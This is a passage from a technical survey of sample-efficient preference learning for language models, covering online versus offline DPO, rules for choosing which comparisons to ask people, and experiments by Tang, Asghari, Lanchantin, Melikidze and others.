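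An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the mechanism better than it supports the exact bound. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by iterative DPO, with a reward model supplying the preferences. After three rounds, the trained policy beat the starting model in 91.2% of comparisons when both responses in each training pair came from the latest policy, and in 89.4% when one response always came from the starting model.

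### Rules for choosing the next question

A person's answer can be hard to predict because the system does not know which reward model is right or because the person is undecided. Only the first kind of uncertainty makes a question worth asking. Suppose four candidate reward models are equally likely to be right. For one pair of responses, all four predict that people will choose A 50% of the time, so the answer cannot favour any candidate over the others. For another pair, the candidates predict 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. The average is again 50%, but an answer of A raises the probability of each of the first two candidates from 25% to 45% and lowers that of each of the other two to 5%.

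Information gain measures this difference. It is the entropy of the answer under the system's current estimates, minus the average entropy the answer would have if the right candidate were known. This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits, for the second. The variance of the candidates' predictions takes less computation, and is 0 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second. Asghari and colleagues apply the same idea by asking about the pair on which their 100 reward estimates disagree most.

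A pair of responses can split the candidates evenly and still yield little information. If four candidates predict a 51%, 51%, 49% and 49% chance that the first response is preferred, they are split two against two, but the answer yields only about 0.0003 bits. Under the fixed error rate that Pallone and colleagues assume, this pair would be as informative as any other even split.

The optimal design described earlier, which limits the largest uncertainty about any single response, is called G-optimal. A D-optimal design instead minimizes the size of the region of plausible weights. Under Bradley-Terry, both calculations should also account for the slope of the curve. That slope depends on the unknown scores, so rough estimates from a first batch of answers help.

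In Thompson sampling, the system randomly draws one plausible set of scores, with likelier sets drawn more often, trains a policy as if those scores were correct, and tests the result. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare one output of this policy with one from the previous policy. They use Thompson sampling because the usual alternative, an explicit bonus for uncertainty, is computationally intractable in many reinforcement learning problems. Over T rounds, the total loss from using imperfect policies is at most of the order of √(κ × d³ × T), where κ is the inverse of the smallest slope and is about 150 for gaps of up to 5. A second version collects a batch of possible comparisons and uses optimal design to choose which ones to ask, so several people can answer at once.

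### Optimism and uninformative questions

Many online methods rely on optimism. They assume the most favourable scores compatible with the answers, so the policy tries responses that might be excellent. Offline learning does the opposite, using pessimism to protect against thin data. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that an optimistic learner can explore the right responses and still ask the wrong questions about them.

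In Li and Yan's first example, response A scores 1 while B and C score 0. An earlier method, VPO, measures scores relative to a fixed reference, which here is A. If the first question compares B with C, the answer gives no information about how either compares with A, so VPO's optimism treats both as possibly much better than A. The policy then produces B and C almost exclusively. Because VPO draws both responses in each question from this policy, the next question compares B with C again. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a point below the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with 1/β, where β sets the penalty for drift. With a maximum score of 1 and β = 0.1, this lasts for about 11,000 rounds.

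Li and Yan's second example shows how learning can fail even when one of the two responses is drawn from the starting model. Suppose the starting model nearly always writes a response that scores 0, while two rare responses score 10 and 8. Both beat the usual response more than 99.9% of the time, so these comparisons hardly reveal which of the two is better. A direct comparison would favour the better one 88% of the time. The proven loss in this example is much smaller, at least 0.01 points with a probability of at least 1 in 64.

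Li and Yan instead draw one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, and update the reference in every round. Their bound avoids the exponential terms, but it covers a finite list of responses to a single prompt and grows with the square of the number of responses, so it doesn't help with the enormous number of texts a language model could write.

Chen and colleagues, Li and Yan, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues all compare the current policy with a recent one. This gives live labelling an advantage beyond coverage. As the current policy improves, the comparison policy must change to stay similar in quality, and a developer who writes every question in advance cannot know which responses will be closely matched later.

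### Width and location of the uncertainty

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise optimal design for considering only the width of the uncertainty about a score gap. Suppose the plausible gap runs from 0.5 to 2.5 for one pair of responses and from −0.2 to 0.4 for another. A G-optimal rule selects the first pair because its range is wider. But every value in that range is positive, so it is already clear which response people prefer. The second range includes both negative and positive values, so the preference for that pair is still uncertain.

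The rule picks the pair whose range would have to shrink most before it excluded zero. The required shrinkage is half the width of the range minus the distance of its centre from zero. This is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for the second, so the rule picks the second. The rule combines optimal design's focus on uncertainty with the older heuristic of asking about the pairs that seem most evenly matched.

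Zhao and Jun work out the saving for a simple case with d separate features, where the gap is 1 for every feature but one, where it is ε. A rule based on width spreads the questions almost evenly across features and needs on the order of d/ε² answers. Their rule stops asking about a feature once its sign is clear and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

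They also analyse a more elaborate method and show that the main term of its guarantee is close to a lower bound that applies to every method. The guarantee cannot be achieved with few answers. With ten features, 100 pairs, true gaps of up to 1 and 95% confidence, the warm-up stage alone requires more than three million answers. People must also answer all the questions from the main stage a second time at the end. The method's confidence bound is valid only for questions chosen without looking at the answers, so the answers that guided the selection cannot be used for the final guarantee.

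Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. They kept a small language model frozen and trained only a linear scoring layer on top, revealing stored labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out labels better than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while the method of asking about the closest calls started slowly and caught up. In a second test, each trained scorer was used to pick the best of eight new replies to 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models were used to evaluate the picks. The results favoured the simpler rule at all three budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero and the advantage over D-optimal design was small.

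A synthetic test of Zhao and Jun's elaborate method used 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The hard pairs all varied along one shared direction, so asking only about close calls used up the questions on that direction and left many easy pairs unresolved. Zhao and Jun's method settled the most pairs at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. The test counted a pair as settled when its estimated range excluded zero, which is also what the method is designed to achieve.

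Zhao and Jun aim to rank every pair correctly, including near-ties. A developer who only wants a good policy loses little by misordering two nearly equal responses, and people also find near-ties the hardest to judge. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate ranking improves the trained policy.

### A few answers from each person

All these rules assume a single set of scores. With many respondents, how the answers are spread across people also limits what the developer can learn. Suppose 10,000 people each answer the same question once, and 60% choose A. Perhaps 60% of them always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, or perhaps each person picks A with 60% probability. Both would produce the same data, and answers from a million more people, each asked once, would not show which is correct.

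Personalisation helps if the population is divided, but not if everyone is merely unsure. In the divided population, a system that learns each person's taste can satisfy everyone, while a single policy that always gives A disappoints 40% of people.

Asking people the same question twice can distinguish a divided population from a uniformly unsure one, which no number of single answers can do. In the divided population, everyone gives the same answer twice. Among uniformly unsure people, two independent answers match 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. If ten people answer twice, the chance that all ten pairs match is about 0.1% when everyone is unsure. Twenty answers can therefore be enough, provided people do not simply remember and repeat their first choice.

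Mixed cases are harder to tell apart. In one population, half the people choose A 30% of the time and the other half choose it 70% of the time. In another, 8% always choose A, 8% always choose B, and the remaining 84% choose each half the time. In both populations, A gets half the votes and two answers from the same person match 58% of the time. Even three answers per person can't distinguish them. With four answers per person, it would take around 550 people, or 2,200 answers, to tell with 95% reliability whether there are minorities who always choose the same option.

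Ten answers from one person, with a 20% error rate, carry at most 2.8 bits, enough to single out one of about seven equally likely profiles. A system that describes the person's taste in much more detail after ten such answers must get the extra detail from its prior assumptions.

### What other people's data can add

A good prior reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose there are 1,024 possible profiles, and data from other people show that 90% of the population is spread evenly over 16 of them and the other 10% evenly over the remaining 1,008. The entropy falls from 10 bits to about 5.1. At a 20% error rate, the minimum number of answers needed falls from 36 to about 18 on average.

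Needing fewer answers for common types means needing more for people with rare profiles. Each rare profile now starts with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so identifying it takes about 13.3 bits, or 48 answers. After ten answers, the system will probably mistake someone with a rare profile for one of the common types. If the prior gives that profile zero probability, no number of answers will correct the mistake.

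Other people's data can also show which features matter. If a reply has 100 measurable features but people's tastes differ along only three combinations of them, a new user's answers need to determine only three weights. The d² term in Ji and colleagues' bound then falls from 10,000 to 9. This works as long as the new user's tastes differ from other people's along those same three combinations.

### Cheap and costly answers

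Developers can often choose between a quick judgement and a careful one. If errors are independent, they can compare the two by information per unit of cost. A quick answer that is wrong 30% of the time carries at most 0.12 bits, and a careful one that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits, so it is worth paying up to about four and a half times as much for the careful answer. The calculation fails if quick answers share a bias, for example towards longer responses, because collecting more of them does not remove the bias.

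Dong and colleagues analyse a related problem, in which a developer divides a budget between true values and comparisons. Two AI models guess a number for each item, such as how polite a message is, and in a comparison a person says which guess is closer to the truth. If a comparison costs 1 unit and a true value costs 10, a developer with 1,000 units could buy 100 true values, or 50 true values and 500 comparisons. If the guesses are 2 and 4 and the person says that 4 is closer, the truth lies above 3, but it could be 3.5 or 9. They show that comparisons alone, or with a negligible share of true values, do not lead to the right estimate even with unlimited data. Comparisons are worth adding only when the information they provide justifies their cost.

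The method first uses a small set of fully labelled items to learn where each kind of answer reduces uncertainty most. It then assigns every other item probabilities of receiving a true value, a comparison or no human answer, and draws at random. In the politeness test, Dong and colleagues derived the comparisons from stored human scores, so the test did not include the carelessness or bias that quick judgements can have. Matters of taste also have no true value to collect. The nearest substitute is a person's own careful judgement, but using it as the standard assumes that further thought brings people closer to what they want.

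## Experiments that keep the human labels fixed and change only the sampling

Song and colleagues' summarisation test suggested that part of the gain from online learning needs no new human answers. Experiments can measure that part by comparing stored responses with fresh ones while keeping the human labels fixed.

### The same loss on stored and fresh responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), using four public datasets of human preferences. Three covered summaries, helpful replies and harmless replies, and the fourth contained votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots.

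The researchers trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human answers and treated its judgements as the truth. This model relabelled all the stored pairs, and the offline policy trained on them. The researchers also fitted a smaller proxy model, with 770 million parameters, to the same relabelled pairs, and it judged the responses that the online policy wrote during training. Both policies therefore depended on the same set of golden labels. After training, the golden model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong policy.

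Both policies were trained with the IPO loss, which is related to DPO. For each pair, IPO measures how much training has raised the log probability of the winner relative to the loser, and penalises the squared difference between that increase and a fixed target. DPO's loss has no such target and keeps falling as the increase grows.

Tang and colleagues plotted win rates against the KL divergence from the starting model, so that a policy would not look better just because it had trained for longer. On all four datasets, win rates rose with divergence and then fell. Online training reached a higher peak on each and generally did better at the same divergence. The difference in peaks was larger for summaries and helpful replies than for the other two datasets. Tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because the offline results pooled several learning rates, penalties and training lengths,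 while the online runs used one fixed setting, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation data. However, online training used more computation, which the KL divergence does not measure.

### What is wrong with the stored pairs?

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because its responses are more varied. They saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Shuffling them a little did no harm, but in random order they were little better than the original stored pairs, except on Chatbot Arena, where they nearly matched online training. Variety alone therefore can't explain most of the gap. It also matters that the policy trains on responses close to those it would currently write.

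Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training does worse because the stored responses are too poor. They generated new pairs from the finished online policy, which wrote much better responses, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting policy. It worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. The original pairs were also hard to improve on, probably because the starting policy had been fine-tuned on those same responses. A developer who can collect only one batch of human answers should therefore ask about responses that the model is likely to write, even if a stronger model could write better ones.

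Offline policies were better than online policies at telling good responses from bad ones, but they wrote worse responses. This counts against the idea that poor classification explains the gap. Each policy was tested by picking, from each stored pair, the response whose probability had risen more since the start of training. The offline policies' picks matched the golden model's on 60% to 70% of the pairs, and the online policies' picks on slightly less than half. Among the offline runs, better classification was not associated with better writing either.

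Losses like DPO's can improve even while both responses in a pair become less likely and probability shifts to other responses. Tang and colleagues found that the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely during training, most of all in the offline runs. A policy that trains on its own responses soon samples the ones that have gained probability, so the proxy model's labels can correct it.

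The choice of loss may explain some of the gap between online and offline learning. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of each pair's winner, online training still did better, except on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training, so the variety of the pairs may matter more than their order. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild assumptions, a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO cannot improve the policy on prompts where the starting model is poor without making it worse on prompts where the starting model was already ideal. Their alternative loss achieved higher win rates than DPO-based methods on real preference data.

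In tests of policies with up to 11 billion parameters, larger policies narrowed the gap between online and offline learning only slowly. The proxy stayed the same size in these tests, and Tang and colleagues consider it the bottleneck.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

The benefit of sampling is puzzling because a reward model's labels contain no information about people beyond that in the original human answers. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that online and offline learning should produce the same policy in the ideal case where the reward models and policies can express the same scores and training finds the exact optimum.

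In practice the results differed. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both methods. For the online version, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new training pair. All the sampling took place in one batch, so the procedure was far less interactive than Tang and colleagues'. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the online version still won by 10 to 12 percentage points. The lead was about the same whether training used all of the roughly 93,000 human comparisons or only a fraction of them. Sampling with a reward model fitted to the same human answers could also improve a policy that DPO had already trained on them.

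Swamy and colleagues propose that judging is often simpler to learn than writing. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires the right choice at every junction. Simple rules usually take fewer examples to learn, so a reward model can learn the rule for judging from limited human answers, and reinforcement learning can then use computation to find a policy that satisfies it. Offline DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the answers.

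Several experiments fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger reward models did, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. When summaries were limited to two words, writing became nearly as simple as judging, and the online gain shrank to about one point. The gain disappeared when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Computing this score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. An extra pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

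These results may have other explanations. There are few plausible two-word summaries, so the stored pairs may already cover most of them. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help.

Another result from the same paper suggests that the source of the stored pairs matters. When both responses in every stored pair came from the starting policy and GPT-4o labelled them, a round of online DPO from that policy only matched offline DPO. The reward model was mostly relabelling similar responses. Online training still helped when it started from the policy that offline DPO had produced. A developer whose human answers already concern the model's own responses might therefore train on those answers first, then generate new responses for online training.

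Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge part of this explanation. DPO uses the policy itself as a reward model, which usually ranks responses less accurately than a separate reward model does. They prove that a policy can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, so having to learn both does not explain the gap. If β is 0.1 and correct answers score one point above incorrect ones, the probability of a correct answer needs to rise by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000. A policy that starts with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer could therefore learn to rank answers perfectly and still write a correct one only once in 45 million attempts.

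They confirmed this with the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. A DPO-style judge picked the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the underlying policy never produced a correct route.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the DPO-style score's dependence on exact wording. Raising the score of "The meeting is now on Friday" may leave the score of "They moved it to Friday" unchanged, or even lower it, because the score is computed from the probabilities of the particular words. A separate reward model scores an internal representation of the text, which is often similar for paraphrases. In tests with six language models, separate reward models performed better on paraphrased and translated responses, but DPO-style scores did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics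 or code.

Razin and colleagues measured how well models judge but did not test how well policies perform after training on those judgements. Their results do not cast doubt on the gain from online sampling, but they make its cause less certain. Both explanations for the gain support fitting a separate reward model to the human answers.

### How often to refresh the responses

In semi-online training, an older copy of the policy writes the responses, and the developer updates that copy after a set number of training steps. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied this interval for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. For DPO on ordinary chat requests, an existing reward model chose the best and worst of several responses, and for mathematics, a program checked the answers. Even the offline version used responses from the starting model,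 so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of refreshing the responses during training.

| Training method | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Refresh every 100 steps | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Refresh every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
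| Refresh every 5 steps | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Refresh at every step (online DPO) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

The mathematics scores come from models trained on mathematics and the other scores from models trained on chat. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the response-generating model every 100 steps was enough to get the whole gain for mathematics, but made training too unstable for chat. For chat, refreshing every ten steps nearly matched online training on AlpacaEval but was about seven points behind on Arena-Hard, while every five steps came close on both. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling does no harm. Semi-online training is easier to run because many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues.

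Fresh responses do not help every model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training three models on stored responses with training them on their own responses. A small preference model called PairRM labelled both sets, so differences between labellers could not affect the result. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Model | Start | After one round on stored responses | After one round on its own responses |
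|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr did benefit from its own responses in a second round of training. After a first round on stored responses, training on its own raised its win rate to 33.3%, while another round on stored responses raised it only to 23.8%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and then high-quality ones to refine its behaviour. Phi-2 apparently never reached the later stage. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the same limitation, which is that online preference training mostly reshapes what a model already produces. If a weak model never writes a good response, even an accurate reward model can't select one.

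A reward model can also estimate how much better one response is than another, as well as which is better. Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy methods that learn from these differences converge faster than DPO, because they avoid the randomness of individual choices. The differences are still estimated from the original human answers, so any errors in them remain.

A developer with few human answers can probably gain less than the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues suggest. Both groups used ready-made judges, and Sun and colleagues treated PairRM as a substitute for people. A reward model fitted to a few hundred answers would make more mistakes than those judges. Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues came closer to the developer's situation, because they trained their reward models only on the labels that the offline policies also received.

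### When a fixed reward model goes stale

A reward model is most reliable for responses like those that people compared. Suppose those responses were 50 to 200 words long and people usually preferred the longer ones. The reward model may learn that length is good. As the policy's replies grow to 800 words, their scores keep rising even though people would find them tedious. This is over-optimisation, and it explains why win rates eventually fell in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

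They also found that as the online policy moved away from the original data, the proxy agreed with the golden model less and less often about the policy's new responses. The proxy was still more accurate than either the online or the offline policy used as a judge, so a stale reward model may remain useful for a while.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that replies grew longer during online chat training because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores. They reduced the problem by adjusting for length when choosing which version of the policy to keep. The chat training also lowered accuracy on Math500, which it did not target, from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained on chat and mathematics together, accuracy was 57.3%.

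Online training can also make a policy's responses less varied. In the mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues found that the entropy of the next word fell sharply, meaning that the policy concentrated its probability on fewer words. If the same happens in a preference task, pairs of new responses may become too similar for human answers about them to be informative. A developer who plans to ask more questions later should keep some earlier versions of the policy, which can provide more varied responses.

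### What this means for a small budget

When human answers are few, it makes sense to start with the gains that need no new answers. The developer can fit a reward model to the existing answers, train the policy on its own responses, and stop before over-optimisation sets in. A weak policy may first need a round of training on varied stored responses.

Live labelling should be compared with sampling that uses a reward model fitted to the original human answers, because its gain over plain DPO would include gains that sampling alone can provide. Suppose plain DPO wins 40% of comparisons, sampling with the reward model wins 51%, and live labelling wins 54%. The new answers then account for only three of the 14 points that live labelling gains over plain DPO.

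A few human answers are worth reserving to check whether the reward model has become less accurate on the policy's latest responses. The developer can ask people to compare pairs of these responses and measure how often the reward model agrees with them. That rate should be compared with the model's agreement on older responses, using human answers it wasn't trained on, because people are inconsistent and even a perfect reward model would agree with them less than 100% of the time. If the model agrees with people on 60 of 100 new pairs, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. With 20 pairs and the same 60% agreement, the range is about 40% to 80%, so the check would reveal only a severe decline. When agreement has clearly fallen, new human answers about the latest responses can correct errors that further sampling would reinforce.

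None of these experiments fitted a reward model to ten or twenty answers from one person. With so few answers, the reward model would have to rely mostly on other people's preferences, and training the policy on more samples could move it towards average preferences instead of that person's.

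## Experiments that put different questions to simulated respondents

Asking new questions is worthwhile only if a system learns more from the answers than it could by training further on the answers it already has. Testing this with people is expensive because each method of choosing questions needs its own set of answers, so most researchers use simulated respondents.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) used both human and simulated respondents. Its systems learned from comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human answers per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human answers per game gave mixed results. The method could also teach behaviors that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips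 from 900 answers, which a person gave in less than an hour.

One set of experiments tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, with a program answering the questions according to the true score. Asking every question at the start worked badly because the first clips showed only the clumsy behaviour of an untrained policy, so the reward model learned only part of what earned points. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless rallies. The full method trained several reward models and asked about the clips on which their predictions disagreed most. This active selection had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

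Those policies started from random movements, so their early clips covered very little of the possible behavior. A language model can write passable replies before anyone compares them, so asking every question at the start could be much less harmful.

### Four procedures and one simulator

The largest saving claimed for language models comes from Asghari and colleagues, published in March 2026. They trained the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects. A Gemini-based reward model, trained on human choices, answered the questions. It scored both responses and then drew the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so its answers were inconsistent when the two scores were close.

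| Procedure | Who writes the responses in a question | Which pair the respondent sees | When the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random | Once, after all the answers |
| Periodic | Policy from the latest round | Random | From scratch after every 25,600 answers |
| Online | Current policy | Random pair out of sixteen responses | A small update after every 64 answers |
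| Information-directed | Current policy | The pair out of sixteen on which the reward estimates disagree most | A small update after every 64 answers |

Even the offline procedure has the benefit of on-policy sampling, which makes it a stricter baseline than plain DPO.

The 100 reward estimates in the information-directed procedure share one language model. Each estimate is the sum of the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the answers. Where there are many answers, the trained networks learn to compensate for the random ones and the 100 estimates agree, but where answers are few, the random differences remain in the estimates. These networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

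After fewer than 20,000 answers, the information-directed policy did as well as the offline policy did after 200,000. The periodic and online procedures also did much better than the offline one. But the periodic procedure is the same as the offline one until it first retrains, after 25,600 answers, so a developer with fewer answers than that would need shorter rounds to benefit from it.

The tenfold figure compares only the offline and information-directed procedures, so it combines the effects of asking during training, choosing the pairs, and training the policies differently. For each prompt, the offline policy learns from one random pair of its own responses. The online and information-directed policies learn from the pair in the question and from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses. They then train on another 64 prompts without new answers, again using responses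 from the top and bottom of the ranking. The researchers tuned each procedure separately but report no run where the offline policy trains on such contrasting pairs. Some of the gain may therefore come from better use of the reward model. The comparison between the online and information-directed procedures is cleaner because both update the policy in the same way.

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues kept the policy improving by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal for each response. In the basic update, a response that the reward model gives a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and its opponent gets −0.2. A nudge of 0.01 would change these to 0.21 and −0.19, so training would raise the first response's probability slightly more than it lowers the second's. Lowering the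 learning rate or going back to an earlier version also avoided the collapse, but produced weaker policies. The best version of online training without a reward model did only somewhat better than the offline procedure.

The paper's abstract also mentions a gain of 1,000 times, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the following form to the results of each procedure:

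win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of answers, a is the number at which the win rate is 50%, and b determines how fast the rest of the way to 100% shrinks. Extending both curves, they predict that a million answers collected by the information-directed procedure would be worth a billion collected offline. A billion is 5,000 times the largest number they tested. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 answers to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed procedure as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.6, the gain at a million answers would be about 100. The measured tenfold gain is much stronger evidence than the prediction.

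The same simulator supplied the training answers and judged the final policies. The judging used 1,000 new prompts, so a policy could not succeed by memorising, but it could still succeed by exploiting quirks of the simulator that people do not share. The paper deliberately omits details needed to reproduce the results, and its prompts come from an internal Google collection, so other groups can test the general method but cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

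### Active selection on smaller tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, had already compared selecting pairs with a more demanding baseline, online training on unselected pairs sampled from the current policy. Their method, SEA, also keeps several reward estimates. It picks one estimate at random and takes the response that this estimate scores highest. It pairs that response with the one for which the estimates disagree most about which of the two is better. The policy then learns by DPO, partly from the respondent's answers and partly from labels generated by the reward estimates.

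The experiments trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model answering in place of people. SEA needed between a half and a fifth as many answers as online training that did not select its pairs to reach the same win rates. Tests of SEA's separate parts on the smallest model showed that choosing better pairs helped and that the extra labels from the reward estimates helped further, so the saving does not come only from the choice of questions.

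Liu and colleagues also distinguished two situations that call for different questions. When a company asks its own users to compare replies, both replies should be good because the users are relying on them. If it pays annotators instead, a poor reply does no harm as long as the annotator's comparison is informative. In their tests, showing two likely good replies gave the highest reply quality during training, but the policy improved more slowly. Pairing a likely good reply with an uncertain one produced the best final policy, ahead of choosing the most uncertain pair.

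SEA did best with both respondents, a reward model and GPT-4o-mini. With the reward model, active preference learning (APL), which uses the policy's implied scores to choose pairs, greatly reduced the number of answers needed for the smallest model but barely reduced it for the largest. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which adds an optimism bonus to the DPO loss, helped the smallest model a little but fell behind unselected training with the larger ones. With GPT-4o-mini, unselected training eventually overtook APL but fell behind XPO.

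*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a small budget of questions per round. In each round, the current policy writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 possible pairs, and the system asks about 50 of them. Without a separate reward model, the method calculates how each pair would change the policy's weights and gives priority to pairs whose effect differs from that of earlier questions. This resembles the optimal designs described earlier, with directions of change in the network in place of known features. If the method starts with a value of 1 for every direction and has asked three questions in the same direction, a fourth in that direction would score √(1/4), or 0.5, and one in an unexplored direction would score 1.

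The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B to summarize Reddit posts and write long answers to questions. A reward model trained on human preferences answered the preference questions and also judged the results on 100 prompts per task. ActiveDPO's responses generally scored highest, but on summaries with Llama-2 its final score was similar to the other methods' scores. Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform more alike with larger models and with very noisy data. A version of APL did well with Gemma but worse than random choice with Llama-2. They suggest that choosing pairs with wide score gaps, as APL does, helps early on, when the model's predictions are often wrong, but later wastes questions on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

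They also found that which data are most useful depends on the model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma on different halves of a dataset and then trained each copy on three sets of comparisons. One set produced the best win rate for the second copy but the worst for the first. A developer who reuses questions that another team selected for a different model may therefore lose much of the benefit of that selection.

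### Uncertain pairs and contrasting pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that the most uncertain pairs can make some of the worst training data, contrary to the idea that a question is worth asking because its answer is uncertain. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models from twelve families wrote responses. A set of reward estimates, updated with each new batch of labels, guided the choice of one pair per prompt. A language model then rated both responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the one with the higher average rating was labelled as preferred. The researchers used the finished datasets to train an eight-billion-parameter policy by DPO and, separately, a reward model.

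The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The policy's gain is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's gain is from RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can identify the better response.

| Selection rule | Preferred pair | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | The least certain outcome | +1.6 | +29.7 |
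| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely good responses | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS | A likely good response and a likely bad one | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The widest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | A large Qwen model against a small one | +13.7 | +10.0 |

The two rules that Melikidze and colleagues introduced, DRTS and DeltaUCB, select contrasting pairs. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full random set. Contrasting pairs also worked well on three other collections of prompts, the largest with 272,000 prompts, and with two alternatives to DPO.

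More than half of DRTS's average advantage over random choice comes from AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the replies and DRTS led by 18 points. Its lead was only 3.1 points on mathematics problems and 2.2 points on following exact instructions, both of which programs can check. These smaller leads still exceed the 0.8 points that the researchers treat as meaningful, at least for the average score.

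Melikidze and colleagues attribute the results to noise in the labels. When two responses are about equally good, the label gives little information about what made the winner better, but DPO still pushes the policy towards the winner and away from the loser. A pair with a wide gap in quality gives the policy a clear direction.

However, the winner of such a pair is often easy to predict without asking anyone. DeltaQwen always treats the large model's response as the winner, so it uses no labels. It still gave the best policy under DPO, although it did poorly with the two alternatives to DPO and when training reward models. So part of the benefit that seems to come from asking efficient questions actually comes from choosing the responses well. This works for general quality, which tends to improve with model size, but finding out whether a particular reader prefers short replies to long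 ones still requires asking someone.

### When random choice does as well

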